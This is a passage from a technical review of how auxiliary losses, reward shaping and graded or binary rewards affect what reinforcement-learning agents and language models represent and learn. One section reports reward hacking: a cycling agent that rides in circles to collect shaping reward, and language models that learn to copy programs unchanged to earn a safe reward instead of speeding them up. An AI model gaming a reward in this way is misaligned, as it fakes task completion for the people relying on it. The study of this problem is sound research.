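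The best-known early example is UNREAL, which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016. Besides playing for reward, this agent learned to predict upcoming rewards and to change the pixels on its screen. In *Work in Progress*, Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020) cite the UNREAL paper's finding that auxiliary tasks made learning less sensitive to training settings. They also point out that an auxiliary loss may help a network reach the same representation sooner or lead it to a different one. It is impossible to determine which happened from reward curves alone.

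### Feature collapse under zero reward

The reward gradient can also vanish at the start of training. If rewards are sparse and a new agent never reaches one, every reward is zero, so a value head that always outputs zero makes no error.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out what this does to the trunk. They write the values of all states as $V=\Phi\mathbf{w}$, where each row of $\Phi$ lists the features of one state (its activations in the last hidden layer) and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights of the value head. With zero reward and equal learning rates, temporal-difference learning gives

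$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}=-(I-\gamma P)\Phi\mathbf{w}\mathbf{w}^\top, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt}=-\Phi^\top(I-\gamma P)\Phi\mathbf{w},$$

where $P$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under the current policy.

In an environment with one state, a network with one feature $\varphi$ and one weight $w$ can learn a value of zero in two ways. Training shrinks both numbers until their product, the predicted value, is zero, while $\varphi^2-w^2$ stays constant. If they start at $\varphi=2$ and $w=1$, the weight falls to 0 and the feature stops at 1.73. If they start at $\varphi=1$ and $w=2$, the feature falls to 0. In the first case the feature stays above zero but stops learning, because its gradient is proportional to the weight. Lyle and Rowland warn that sparse rewards can stall a network's features in this way.

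When a network's value heads have fixed random weights, its features $\Phi$ follow $d\Phi/dt=-(I-\gamma P)\Phi$ as the number of heads grows, where $P$ is the policy's state-transition matrix and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A pattern of activation across states that is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$ shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\kappa$. Patterns that vary little between neighbouring states have eigenvalues close to 1, so they last longest.

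The tank is an example if the drift is uniform, reflects off the ends and does not depend on the valve. The table tracks three patterns of activation across the levels, each a constant or a cosine wave, with $\gamma=0.99$ and no reward.

| Pattern across levels | Eigenvalue | Left at $t=20$ | Left at $t=200$ | Final gain with random cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same activation at every level | 1 | 82% | 14% | 100 |
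| One smooth slope from empty to full | 0.984 | 59% | 0.5% | 38 |
| Five alternating slopes | 0.637 | 0.06% | 0% | 2.7 |

At $t=20$ the features still vary smoothly with the level but have lost their finer patterns. Temporal-difference learning smooths the features in this way even without reward, because it makes each state's prediction depend on the predictions for the states that follow. By $t=200$ the features have lost almost all information about the level, and the little activation that remains is nearly the same everywhere. Extra heads for other policies or discount factors do not prevent this collapse, because their targets are all zero too.

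The last column shows the effect of *random cumulants*, which are reward signals that assign a random number to each state. Each auxiliary head predicts the discounted future sum of one such signal. With many heads, the features converge to $(I-\gamma P)^{-1}Z$, where $Z$ is a random matrix. Each pattern's final size is therefore proportional to $1/(1-\gamma\kappa)$, so the smooth slope remains and the features still depend on the level.

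The theory keeps the heads' weights fixed, but real agents train them too. When Lyle and Rowland let the weights change in a small grid world, a feature first resembled a smooth pattern, as predicted, but later became a rapidly alternating one.

They then added auxiliary heads to a version of DQN and trained it on five Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. They also used a harder version of Pong without negative rewards. The agent with random cumulants generally did well when rewards were sparse, especially on Montezuma's Revenge. To the researchers' surprise, it also improved on games with dense rewards, although its learning was unstable on one of them, Seaquest. These results are game scores, so they support the theory's prediction about performance but don't show what the features encoded.

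### Losing the ability to learn

Changing targets may also harm a network, even when they are not zero. An agent's targets change whenever it finds a new reward or improves its policy. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) defines *capacity loss* as a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets with a limited amount of training. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits with 30 successive sets of arbitrary targets. Small networks fitted the later sets worse than the earlier ones, while networks with about a million weights improved. The researchers also trained saved copies of three kinds of Atari agent on random targets. In most games, copies from later in the agent's training fitted these targets modestly worse than earlier copies.

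A measure that takes less computation is the *feature rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns in the last hidden layer. For $n$ sampled states with features $\phi(\mathbf{X})$, it is the number of singular values of $\phi(\mathbf{X})/\sqrt n$ above a small cut-off. A tank network with one unit for "above 50" and another for "below 50" has a feature rank of 2 and, as before, could not adapt to a threshold of 60 by changing only its final layer.

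Feature rank fell consistently only in sparse-reward games. On Montezuma's Revenge, training on random cumulants raised both the rank and the score. But Lyle and colleagues report that this auxiliary loss can slow learning in complex games with dense rewards, presumably because the random targets interfere with the real target. The 2021 experiments had instead shown gains on dense-reward games.

Among games that are hard for Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half as much as an average human. One agent playing sparse Pong made progress only after its rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that an agent needs enough feature rank to learn, though rank alone does not guarantee learning. The correlation between rank and score across games is weak evidence for this, since an agent that rarely scores also has less varied targets to learn from,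 which could keep its rank low.

Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), is a more direct test. It adds heads to the network and trains them to reproduce the outputs they gave before training. This raised scores substantially in sparse-reward games such as Montezuma's Revenge. The targets come from an untrained network, so they contain no information about the game beyond what random weights extract from the screen. An auxiliary loss can therefore increase reward by keeping the network able to learn, without teaching it any particular quantity.

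Later research often calls the problem *loss of plasticity*. Lyle's doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), reports a subtler form, in which early prediction targets have so little structure that agents are prone to memorising individual situations instead of generalising. The thesis proposes distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the trained network's outputs.

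### What each target forces the network to keep

Other auxiliary targets do contain information about the environment, but the network needs different parts of it for different targets. The table compares five common targets, using the tank as an example where possible.

| Target | What the network must keep | In the tank | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Everything the target includes | The level | Hidden state from a simulator |
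| Next observation | Whatever makes observations predictable, relevant or not | The level and any other predictable reading | None |
| Reward for each action | Expected immediate reward | $p$, or only the side if the gauge is exact | None |
| Action taken between two observations (inverse dynamics) | Enough to tell which action caused the change | Nothing, if the valve does not affect the level | None |
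| Own position | The sum of past movements | No counterpart | The agent's coordinates |

A reward target adds little to what a value head already learns, and an inverse-dynamics target can miss the reward-relevant quantity. Rakelly and colleagues proved that predicting the future given the agent's actions is sufficient, and they give counterexamples showing that two similar objectives are not. One drops the action and maximises only $I(Z_{t+1};Z_t)$, the information that the current representation $Z_t$ gives about the next.

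The counterexample has four states, and the training data come from random actions. From $s_0$, one action leads to $s_1$ and the other to $s_2$. From $s_3$, the effects of the two actions are swapped. From $s_1$ and $s_2$, the agent goes to either $s_0$ or $s_3$, and only $s_2$ gives a reward. The agent therefore needs to tell $s_0$ from $s_3$ to choose the right action.

If the representation keeps all four states separate, the next state has an entropy of 2 bits, and knowing the current state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. If it merges $s_0$ and $s_3$, the entropy of the next representation falls to 1.5 bits. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit from the merged state and zero from the other two, or 0.5 bits on average. The objective is the same in both cases:

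$$2-1=1.5-0.5=1\text{ bit}.$$

If the objective leaves out the action, it scores no higher when the network keeps the two states apart than when it merges them. If the objective includes the action, the separate states score $2-0=2$ bits and the merged ones only $1.5-0.5=1$ bit. Rakelly and colleagues found that planning with the merged states earned half the best possible return.

A network trained with an inverse-dynamics loss can also discard information needed for control, because it may drop anything the agent cannot influence, even if the reward depends on it. Adding reward prediction does not fix this. For example, two states can give the same immediate reward even though the same action leads from them to states with different rewards. A network can represent the two states identically and still identify every action and predict every immediate reward.

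These proofs assume that only the auxiliary objective trains the representation. In an agent with a shared trunk, the reward gradient could restore a missing distinction, but only after the agent has found rewards that depend on that distinction.

### How far ahead to predict

Predicting the next observation can also be too easy a task to produce an orderly representation. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained networks on a task with $S$ places in a line. The network received a place $s$ and a move $a$ of at most $A$ steps in either direction, and had to output the place $s+a$. Each place had its own input unit, so the input did not show that place 5 is next to place 6.

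When moves were short, deep networks solved the task without arranging the places in order. When the longest move was half the length of the line, the activations in the last hidden layer formed an ordered curve. The shortest range of moves that produced this order grew in proportion to $S$, and shallow networks did not produce it reliably.

Ratzon and Barak explain this by the tendency of deep networks to settle on solutions with few independent directions. With short moves, the network can store each place's neighbours separately. With long moves, a solution that adds the move to the position accounts for much more of the data. They could derive the effect exactly only for places in a circle, where the effective number of directions in the best linear predictor is

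$$\frac{S^3}{(2A+1)(S^2+2AS+S-4A^2-4A-1)}.$$

For 100 places, this number falls from about 19 to 2 when the longest move rises from 2 to 20 steps. But in one type of network, the representation was simplest when $A$ was about half of $S$ and became more complex as $A$ increased further.

The tank's gauge returns a number, so neighbouring levels give similar readings and predicting one step ahead can be enough. If the gauge returned an arbitrary symbol for each centimetre, a network predicting one step ahead might learn only which symbols tend to follow each other. But all of these networks learned by supervision rather than by choosing actions for reward.

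Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal tested whether a longer prediction horizon increases reward. Their agents played three memory tasks in the 3D game engine VizDoom while predicting a discounted sum of future images, with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Agents with longer horizons sometimes did better than agents that only reconstructed the current image, but there was no consistent trend. The study did not probe the networks, so a longer horizon could have changed the representation without affecting the score.

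### Readable quantities and higher scores

Two studies measured both what could be decoded with a linear probe and how well the agent performed. In *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), the agent plays Skyjo, a card game in which players try to hold a low total while many cards lie face down. The baseline was MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of a game and searches it for good moves. SkyNet adds two heads that predict who will win and how the players will rank. Like the policy and value heads, they receive the network's internal state combined with codes for the number of players, whose turn it is and which player is being evaluated.

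Haile fitted linear probes to 44,179 decisions from 150 games. The probes explained a small share of the variance in the totals of the player's own face-down cards ($R^2=0.076$) and the opponent's ($R^2=0.168$). Probes of the baseline network did worse than guessing the average, as did probes of SkyNet's internal state before the player codes were added.

The player codes contain no information about the cards, so anything the probe learned about the cards must already have been in the earlier state in a form the probe could not decode. The scores should also be compared with those of a probe given only the number of face-down cards, which every player can see. The average Skyjo card is worth about 5 points, so this number already helps to predict the cards' total. The comparison would show whether SkyNet had inferred anything further about the hidden cards.

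SkyNet's play improved much more than one might expect from these scores. After 1,000 training iterations, it won 75.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the baseline. But Haile changed the heads and the player codes together and did not train a version with only one of them. Switching off the codes in the finished agent made it lose 81.1 per cent of games to the intact version. This shows that the trained agent relies on the codes, but not how much the auxiliary losses contributed.

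The second agent needed to keep track of its position, which it could not observe. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 squares in which an agent looks for food and water, avoids predators and sleeps. The network receives the agent's health, food, water and energy levels as inputs, and the reward at each step depends only on which side of a threshold these levels are on. The reward never depends directly on position, but the agent has to find its way back to food in a landscape that changes with every episode.

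An auxiliary head predicted the agent's position $p_t$ relative to its starting point, with the loss

$$L_{\text{aux}}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert\hat p_t-p_t\rVert^2\right]$$

and a weight of 0.025. A linear read-out of the recurrent network's 512 units could then recover the agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Without the auxiliary loss, the read-outs did no better than chance. The chance level came from the agent's average displacement, which a rough estimate of position might not beat, so the result rules out a precise linear code better than it rules out any trace of position.

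Removing the loss lowered performance in large arenas but not in small ones, and it barely changed how the agents moved. Simmons-Edler and colleagues attribute the lower performance to the missing position information, but they did not edit the position direction to test whether the agent used it. In a later article, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that the loss induced complex, animal-like behaviour, although the original comparison found similar movement patterns without it.

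ForageWorld is also only weak evidence that reward alone leads to memory for places or to planning. The read-outs of future position worked only in agents trained to report their current position, even though no loss trained them to predict where they would go.

### When the extra loss interferes

Whether an auxiliary loss helps or hurts in the short run depends on the angle between the two gradients. If $\mathbf{g}_R$ is the gradient of the reinforcement-learning loss and $\mathbf{g}_A$ that of the auxiliary loss, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the reinforcement-learning loss by approximately

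$$-\eta\left(\lVert\mathbf{g}_R\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbf{g}_R^\top\mathbf{g}_A\right).$$

Suppose the reinforcement-learning gradient $\mathbf{g}_R$ has length 1, the auxiliary gradient $\mathbf{g}_A$ has length 2, and the angle between them is 120 degrees. Their dot product is then −1, so any auxiliary weight $\lambda$ above 1 makes the combined step harmful to the policy. When $\mathbf{g}_R$ is zero, as it is before an agent finds any reward, the two gradients do not immediately conflict.

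Such a conflict could explain why SkyNet started slowly, winning only 36.0 per cent of games against the baseline after 125 iterations and 42.2 per cent after 250. Haile suggests that the extra losses competed with the main one while data were scarce, even though their weights started low and rose during training. With an eighth as many games per iteration, both agents were unstable, SkyNet more so.

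Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal found the same sensitivity in VizDoom, where too small or too large a weight lowered the score. The best weight ranged from 10 to 500 on their scale, depending on the task. Yet the loss generally helped even with a poorly chosen weight, and it helped most where the baseline failed. The A2C baseline learned from 128-step sequences but failed to learn from 8-step ones. With the auxiliary loss, agents trained on 8-step sequences matched or exceeded the 128-step baseline on all three tasks. On the one task where they tried it, restoring the amount of data per update without adding the loss did not bring performance up to that baseline.

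## Dense and graded rewards

Besides adding an auxiliary loss, which leaves the reward unchanged, a designer can change the reward itself by giving it at more steps or in more grades. Researchers often describe both changes as making the reward denser, but either can be made without the other, and they affect a network differently. Giving rewards at more steps shortens the delay between an action and the resulting reward, while using more grades distinguishes outcomes that would receive the same binary reward.

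| | Two grades | Many grades |
|---|---|---|
| **One reward per episode** | Hidden automata: 1 for ending in the right state | Maze paths: a score for closeness to the goal and for length |
| **Reward at every step** | Drifting tank: 1 for each right decision | Foraging agents: current satiety |

The maze task comes from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The network writes out a whole path and receives a single score for it. If the shortest route takes 32 moves, a path that ends 8 moves from the goal earns 0.375, and one that arrives after 40 moves earns 0.9.

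A sparse reward can also be informative. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher who knows the optimal action values and designs a sparse reward that speeds up learning.

### Adding reward at every step

*Potential-based shaping* adds reward at every step without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\psi(s)$, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal, and adds

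$$F(s,s')=\gamma\psi(s')-\psi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. When we add up these extra rewards over an episode, discounting later ones, each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. If the last state has a potential of zero, the total is $-\psi(s_0)$, which no action can change. Shaping therefore lowers the expected total reward of every policy by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

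In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this result and a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, the designer can't rule out that any other change to the reward, except rescaling, will make the agent prefer a suboptimal policy. In a seminar presentation of the paper, Klassen (2016) notes that each state's value shifts by the same amount under every policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

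### What remains for the value head

The same cancellation applies starting from any state, so the optimal value after shaping is $V^*(s)-\psi(s)$. Setting $\psi = V^*$ makes every optimal value zero, so $V^*$ is the best potential.

Suppose an agent moves forward or back along a chain of three states, with $\gamma=0.9$. Moving forward from state 3 ends the episode with a reward of 1. All other moves earn 0, and moving back from state 1 leaves the agent where it is. The table shows the rewards before and after shaping with $\psi=V^*$.

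| State | $V^*$ | Original reward, forward | Original reward, back | Shaped reward, forward | Shaped reward, back | Shaped optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.081 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.190 | 0 |

For example, moving back from state 2 earns $0.9\times0.81-0.90=-0.171$. Without shaping, both moves from state 2 earn 0, and the agent can learn which is better only after it reaches the end. With shaping, a wrong move immediately earns a negative reward. Malegaonkar and colleagues note that the shaped one-step reward is the optimal *advantage*, which is an action's value minus the value of the best action. An agent that considers only its next reward will therefore act optimally.

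Before shaping, the value head had to output 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 in the three states, so the network had to represent the agent's position. After shaping, once the policy is optimal, the value head can output zero in every state and no longer needs the position. The policy head doesn't need it either, because the best move is the same in all three states.

A new agent's value head still has differences to learn, because it predicts reward under the current policy. If the agent moves at random, the shaped values are about −0.38, −0.38 and −0.26. These differences fade as the policy improves. The value head could then lose features it had learned earlier, as in Lyle and Rowland's analysis of zero rewards, unless the policy head also needs them. However, in Allchin's hidden automata, where the right final symbol depends on the state, agents trained with oracle shaping did learn to represent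 the state.

Shaping can also make a network represent more than the task requires. In the drifting tank with an exact gauge, the optimal value is $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every level, or 10 when $\gamma=0.9$, so an accurate value head needs no information about the level. If the designer adds shaping with $\psi(x)=x/100$, the optimal value becomes 9.45 at 55 cm and 9.05 at 95 cm, so the value head has to track the level, even though the best policy is unchanged and the added reward does not depend on the valve. Shaping here has the same effect as an auxiliary loss for predicting the level. This follows from the formula, but an experiment is needed to show how strongly shaping affects a trained network's hidden layers.

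### Why a safe potential may not help

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) compares two Q-learning agents that store a separate estimate for every state and action. One receives shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by the potential $\psi(s)$. Given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at every step. In the chain, if the shaped agent starts with estimates of zero and the other starts with $V^*(s)$ for both actions, each has an error of −0.171 after moving back from state 2. The shaped agent learns only what the potential leaves out, while the other agent's estimates include the potential from the start.

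Most ways of choosing actions depend only on differences between the estimates for a state, so the two agents also behave identically. The proof covers estimates stored in tables, not neural networks. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may also help an agent with a restricted representation of the state, since the designer can calculate the potential from the full state.

The equivalence also shows how shaping can slow learning. An agent may take exponentially long to first reach the goal if its initial estimates are too low, but the time grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions if they are optimistic and the environment is deterministic. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a proof of invariance shows that shaping is safe, not that it helps. It cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the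 potential improved deep reinforcement learning, although in theory this makes no difference. Wiewiora's result suggests this may be because the constant changes how far the network's initial outputs are from the values it has to learn.

The timing of rewards matters as well as their number. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a group of agents had to cross two lasers to reach an exit. The group received a shaping reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, and the delay before that reward varied between experiments. The agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner, even though the number of rewards was the same.

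Other comparisons measure behaviour. In *SA-VLA* (2026), a robot policy trained faster and more steadily with rewards for intermediate progress than with sparse rewards. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares four rewards for a travel-planning agent, from dense rewards to one given only for complete success, and tests how well the agent plans. Allchin's comparison is unusual because he also probed the networks trained with and without shaping.

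### Thresholding a continuous score

Ramasubramanian and colleagues changed the number of reward grades without changing how often the reward came. Their network took a photograph as input and drew a box around an object. It had a pretrained ResNet-50 image encoder and four output heads, which set the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height, each to one of 50 values. The reward was the *overlap score*, the area shared by the drawn and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Each box was a complete episode and received one reward.

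They also trained networks on binary versions of this reward, which gave 1 if the overlap exceeded a threshold (0.5 or 0.75) and 0 otherwise. The table shows the approximate share of new images that passed each test.

| Training reward | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous overlap score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
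| 1 if overlap exceeds 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

All three networks did equally well on the easiest test, but the binary rewards led to much less precise boxes. If a box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction $d$ of its width, the overlap is $(1-d)/(1+d)$. Suppose the object is 20 steps wide on the network's 50-step scale. The overlap then stays above 0.5 for shifts of up to 6 steps, above 0.75 for up to 2 steps, and above 0.9 for only 1 step. A network trained with the 0.5 threshold therefore gets the full reward for a box that is 6 steps off, and moving the box closer doesn't increase the reward.

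Uncertainty may give a network some reason to be precise, because a box aimed at the centre of the acceptable range is less likely to miss it. This could explain why the network trained at 0.5 still passed the 0.75 test on 30 per cent of images. Sampling more boxes per image during training cannot restore distinctions that the threshold has removed. When Ramasubramanian and colleagues increased the number of samples, the binary-trained networks levelled off on the stricter tests, while the network with the continuous reward kept improving.

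Raising the threshold only partly solves the problem, because with a threshold close to 1, almost every box would earn 0 and the network would have little reward to learn from. A continuous score rewards rough boxes early in training and still distinguishes good boxes from better ones later.

It also matters how the algorithm uses the grades. If $r$ is the score, the expected reward is the average over all thresholds $\tau$ of the probability of exceeding $\tau$. Ramasubramanian and colleagues' method, TailRL, averages the logarithms of these probabilities instead:

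$$J_{\text{RL}}=\int_0^1 P(r>\tau)\,d\tau, \qquad J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1 \log P(r>\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The logarithm gives each threshold a weight of $1/P(r>\tau)$ in the gradient. If half the boxes exceed an overlap of 0.5 and one in a hundred exceeds 0.9, the weights are 2 and 100, so TailRL gives more weight to precise boxes while they are still rare. With a binary reward, TailRL reduces to the existing method MaxRL, which the researchers used for the two thresholded networks. The comparison in the table therefore changes the reward but not the underlying objective.

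GRPO and RLOO, two standard algorithms that maximise expected reward, did worse than TailRL with the same continuous score, even when they sampled 1,024 boxes per image and TailRL sampled 16. A version of TailRL that calculated the exact probabilities of all 6.25 million possible boxes matched or outperformed networks trained directly on the true coordinates. Training on a single graded number can thus work as well as training on the correct answer in this task, but it requires a lot of computation.

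These results measure behaviour, so they do not show whether the network trained at 0.5 lacked precise information about the object's edges or had it and did not use it. All three networks started from the same pretrained encoder, which may already have contained this information. Researchers could test this by fitting the same linear probe for the true edges to the last shared layer of each network and to the original encoder. If the probes were equally accurate, the precision would have been lost in the output heads. Lower accuracy for the network trained at 0.5 would suggest that the binary reward had also affected the encoding.

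### Rewarding a stated probability

A binary reward can also make a network output a graded quantity if the policy has to state its chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

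$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The best confidence is therefore $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. The penalty alone would not ensure this, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it can favour wrong answers even when combined with a reward for correctness. An answer with an even chance of being right earns $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a certainly wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with the Brier score, and that other bounded penalties also prevent it if the reward for correctness is large enough.

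With this reward, the optimal policy in the tank with a noisy gauge would not reduce to a single bit. For a reading of 55 on the fine gauge, $p$ is 0.84. Reporting 0.84 gives an average reward of 0.71, while reporting 1 gives 0.68. The hidden layers must therefore carry $p$ to the output. They still don't need the level estimate, because a reading of 65 on the coarse gauge requires the same action and confidence as 55 on the fine gauge. The incentive for accuracy is weak near certainty, as it is for a value head that learns by squared error.

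The environment still supplies only one bit per episode: whether the answer was right. The reward can take many values because it also depends on the model's report. The scoring rule therefore changes what an optimal policy must compute but adds no information about the environment.

Damani and colleagues used the method to train the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Answering these questions requires facts from more than one paragraph, and the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs to vary the amount of evidence. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and the averages for six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

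| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward with scoring rule | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The scoring rule greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with similar accuracy. The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

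The model trained with the scoring rule also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, the first model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When the model trained on the binary reward had to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to the final layer of the binary-trained model to predict whether its answers were right. On HotpotQA, the probe's AUROC was 0.55, close to chance, while the stated confidence of the model trained with the scoring rule reached 0.69. The binary-trained model's final layer must still have contained information about $p$ that the probe did not extract. The model computes the probabilities of the words in its answer from that layer's activations, and the average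 of those probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72.

On mathematics the order was reversed, with 0.65 for the probe and 0.52 for the answer probabilities. The comparison doesn't include a matching probe of the model trained with the scoring rule, so it can't show whether that training created a better internal estimate of $p$ or taught the model to report one it already had.

### When the added reward replaces the goal

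More frequent rewards can change the best policy if they do not take the form of a potential difference. In the three-state chain, suppose a designer adds 0.5 for every forward move. An agent that goes straight from state 1 to the end earns a discounted total of about 2.17. One that moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever earns about 2.63, so the best policy never reaches the end. If the added rewards instead came from potentials of 0 for state 1 and 0.5 for state 2, the forward move would add 0.45 and the backward move would subtract 0.5, and the two would cancel exactly after discounting.

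Klassen quotes a case from Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem in rewards written by language models. Bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer episodes or make the agent delay finishing. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

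Grading a reward can create a different problem, even when the policy that maximizes it is the one the designer wants. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a small language model to rewrite slow computer programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the program's speed relative to the original for a correct one, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of the model's rewrites were incorrect, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster.

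Models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the original program. More than 98 per cent of their programs were correct, but their average reward stayed just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92, so copying was far from the best policy even for average reward, which GRPO and RLOO maximise. A binary reward for beating the original would have given no reward for copying, but the model would have received a reward on only about one attempt in fifty at the start.

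The shortcut also changes what the network needs to represent. To speed up a program, a model has to identify what makes it slow. A model that copies its input can earn a reward of 1 without any information about the program's speed.

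## Language models trained on pass-or-fail rewards

An agent that starts from random weights must learn everything it represents from its training signal, but a language model has already learned to represent many variables from pretraining on text. These may include how hard a problem is or whether a calculation is right. In Allchin's language-model version of the hidden-automaton task, for example, a probe could partly read the automaton's state before any reward training. The question for these models is therefore whether a pass-or-fail reward strengthens, weakens or redirects existing representations. Answering it requires probing the same model both before and after reward training.

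### Sampled answers and a verifier

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier marks each answer 1 or 0, for example by comparing a final number with the known solution, checking a formal proof or running tests on code. Training maximises the expected mark minus a KL penalty of the kind Dymetman analysed.

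The commonest algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then raises or lowers the probability of every word in answer $i$ in proportion to $A_i$. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A close relative, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by $\sigma$.

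Neither algorithm trains a value head. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so the network never has to output its chance of success. If a GRPO-trained model represents that chance, either it learned to do so in pretraining or the estimate helps it choose words.

### Problem difficulty

A problem's difficulty affects the chance of a reward, so it is a natural variable to look for. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted linear probes for difficulty to 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. The difficulty ratings came from item response theory, a statistical method that infers each problem's difficulty from who solves it. The solvers were people for two of the three datasets and other language models for the third.

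| Problems | Solvers behind the ratings | Best rank correlation | Fall in the gap to 1 with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC (mathematics competitions) | People | 0.88 | 10% |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | People | 0.81 | 14% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Language models | 0.58 | 4.5% |

The last column comes from the power laws Lugoloobi and Russell fitted to model size. Size had little effect, and even a model with half a billion parameters reached 0.82 on the AMC problems.

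Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for other models. But the two kinds of rating come from datasets with different problems. School word problems probably vary less in difficulty than competition problems do, which would lower the correlation whether people or models supplied the ratings. Researchers would need both kinds of rating for the same problems to separate the two explanations.

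Lugoloobi and Russell then followed one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through 67 steps of training with a variant of GRPO. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 64.7 to a peak of 76.2 per cent. They fitted new probes to the model saved after each step. Probes for human-rated difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, mainly in the middle layers. Probes for automated difficulty got worse in most early and middle layers, by up to 50 per cent.

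Fitting new probes at each step measures how easily difficulty could be read from the activations, but not whether its direction moved. The automated ratings also reflect which problems were hard for the models that produced them. As Qwen2.5-Math improved, the problems that were hard for it may have become different from those, so the decline does not necessarily mean that it lost a useful variable.

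Lugoloobi and Russell removed the linear trend over training from both probe quality and model accuracy, then compared what was left. Checkpoints with better probes for human-rated difficulty had higher accuracy ($p<0.001$), and those with better probes for automated difficulty had slightly lower accuracy ($p=0.022$). These $p$-values are probably too low, because successive checkpoints of one run are nearly identical, and removing a straight line from two measures that both rise quickly and then level off leaves them correlated. The researchers' computing budget let them track only one training run of this model.

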